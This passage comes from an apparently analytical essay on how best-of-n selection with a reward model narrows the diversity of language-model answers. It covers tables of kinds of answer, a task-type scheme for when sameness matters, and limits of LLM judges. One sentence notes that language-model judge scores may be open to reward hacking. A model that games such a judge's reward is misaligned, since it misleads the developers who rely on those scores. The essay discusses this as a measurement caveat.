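| Kinds of acceptable answer | 12 | 8 |
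| Effective semantic diversity | 12% | 8% |
| Kinds per acceptable answer | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Pairs of acceptable answers that differ in kind | 94% | 88% |
| All pairs in which both are acceptable and they differ in kind | 8% | 80% |

The raw set is ahead on every measure except the last, where it is behind by a factor of ten. The third row exaggerates the raw set's lead, because the number of kinds per answer falls as a set grows, even if the model is the same. For this reason, Shypula and colleagues switched to comparing pairs when they looked only at valid programs.

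None of these figures describes what a user gets, which depends on how many answers the user reads. For answers picked at random from each set, the average number of different acceptable kinds is:

| Answers read | Raw | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |

The raw set overtakes the selected one only at the 36th answer. Almost nobody asks a chatbot the same question 36 times, so selection looks clearly better for an individual user. The loss of four kinds of answer would affect a company that generates thousands of training examples, or a million users as a group, even if each reads only one answer.

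The result also depends on the assumption of equal shares. If 88 of the 95 acceptable selected answers were of one kind and the other seven kinds appeared once each, there would still be eight kinds, but a user who read five of the selected answers would find only 1.35 kinds on average, fewer than in the raw set. A study that reports only how many kinds survived could therefore miss that nearly every answer follows one template.

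### When sameness is what the user wants

Whether a missing kind of answer matters depends on the request. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight types by which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. The last column applies their scheme to convergence under selection.

| Type of request | Example | Meaningful difference | If answers converge |
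|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None | Right |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer | A loss over repeated requests |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome | The task has failed |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | Right for the answer, a possible loss of methods |
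| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy | A loss |
| Factual inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The perspective on the facts | Right for the facts, a loss if it always leaves out the same ones |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on | A loss |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view taken | A loss |

Rewording an answer does not make it meaningfully different in any row. If 16 solutions all find nine divisors by the same method, losing all but one phrasing does no harm. Likewise, a set of 16 rewordings of the same riddle contains only one distinct riddle.

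When a language model is asked to roll a die, best-of-n can reduce diversity without improving quality. All six outcomes are equally good, so a reward model should score them equally. If it scores "four" slightly higher than the rest, and the reference model samples each number with equal probability, best-of-16 will return a four about 95% of the time.

Jain and colleagues checked the scheme with 22 people, who judged whether pairs of GPT-4o responses differed meaningfully. Half saw the definition for the type of request and half did not, and the two groups' majority votes had a rank correlation of 0.90. Language models that used the scheme matched the votes of the group without definitions better (0.90 to 0.94) than embeddings did (0.78). But for creative writing, embeddings reached 0.79, within the models' range of 0.67 to 0.87. Each type of request had only 15 pairs, and the study left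 out mathematical problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them.

The scheme covers repeated answers to one request, so it does not settle whether it is a problem when answers to a thousand different requests all open with the same compliment.

### Who decides what is good enough

A quality threshold can hide a loss of diversity if the judge that applies it has the same preferences as the reward model. The judge will then reject the kinds of answer that selection removes, and their disappearance will not count as a loss. In the example above, suppose that 20 of the 70 rejected raw answers were short, blunt replies of six further kinds, which many readers would have welcomed. The raw set then had 18 acceptable kinds, and selection removed ten of them instead of four.

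This could well have happened in the studies of ordinary text. Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness, coverage and stance, and a judge that favors formatting as GPT-4 Turbo does would give little credit to content that the base model included and the chat model omitted. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that scores from a language-model judge may be open to reward hacking. Using a different judge only partly solves the problem, because reward models can share errors and their scores match human ratings less closely when the raters disagree.

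This objection doesn't apply to their code results, where quality means only whether a program runs. The quality argument is therefore better supported for code than for stories and opinions, where losing variety would matter more.

### How far the argument reaches for best-of-n

Both studies measured trained models, not best-of-n, which can return only answers already in the pool. Llama 2's base model rarely wrote long, two-sided answers when given only the question, so best-of-n could seldom have returned one. The prompt may matter more here than n. Lake and colleagues gave the base model three worked examples and a summary of the chat model's answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest of its five answers was then about as similar to the chat model's as two chat answers are to each other (0.33 against 0.34).

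The mathematics of selection also limits how much narrowing the removal of bad answers can explain. By the same calculation as for the opening compliment, it accounts for log(1/q) nats, where q is the acceptable share of the pool. For a reward model that ranks every acceptable answer above every unacceptable one:

| Acceptable share of the pool | Nats from removing bad answers | Nats left at n = 16 | Nats left at n = 1,000 |
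|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

With a weak reference model and a small pool, selection reduces diversity mostly by removing bad answers. With the same model at n = 1,000, about 80% of the reduction occurs among answers that were already good enough. With a modern chat model, whose answers are mostly acceptable before selection, nearly all of the reduction occurs among acceptable answers even at n = 16. Selecting among acceptable answers may still improve quality, since some are better than others, but the resulting loss of diversity can't be justified as the removal of errors and digressions.

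A developer who only wants to avoid bad answers can do so without losing diversity, by sampling until a response passes a threshold, the method that Beirami and colleagues analysed. This takes 3.3 draws on average when 30% of responses are acceptable, and all 12 kinds of answer keep their original shares.
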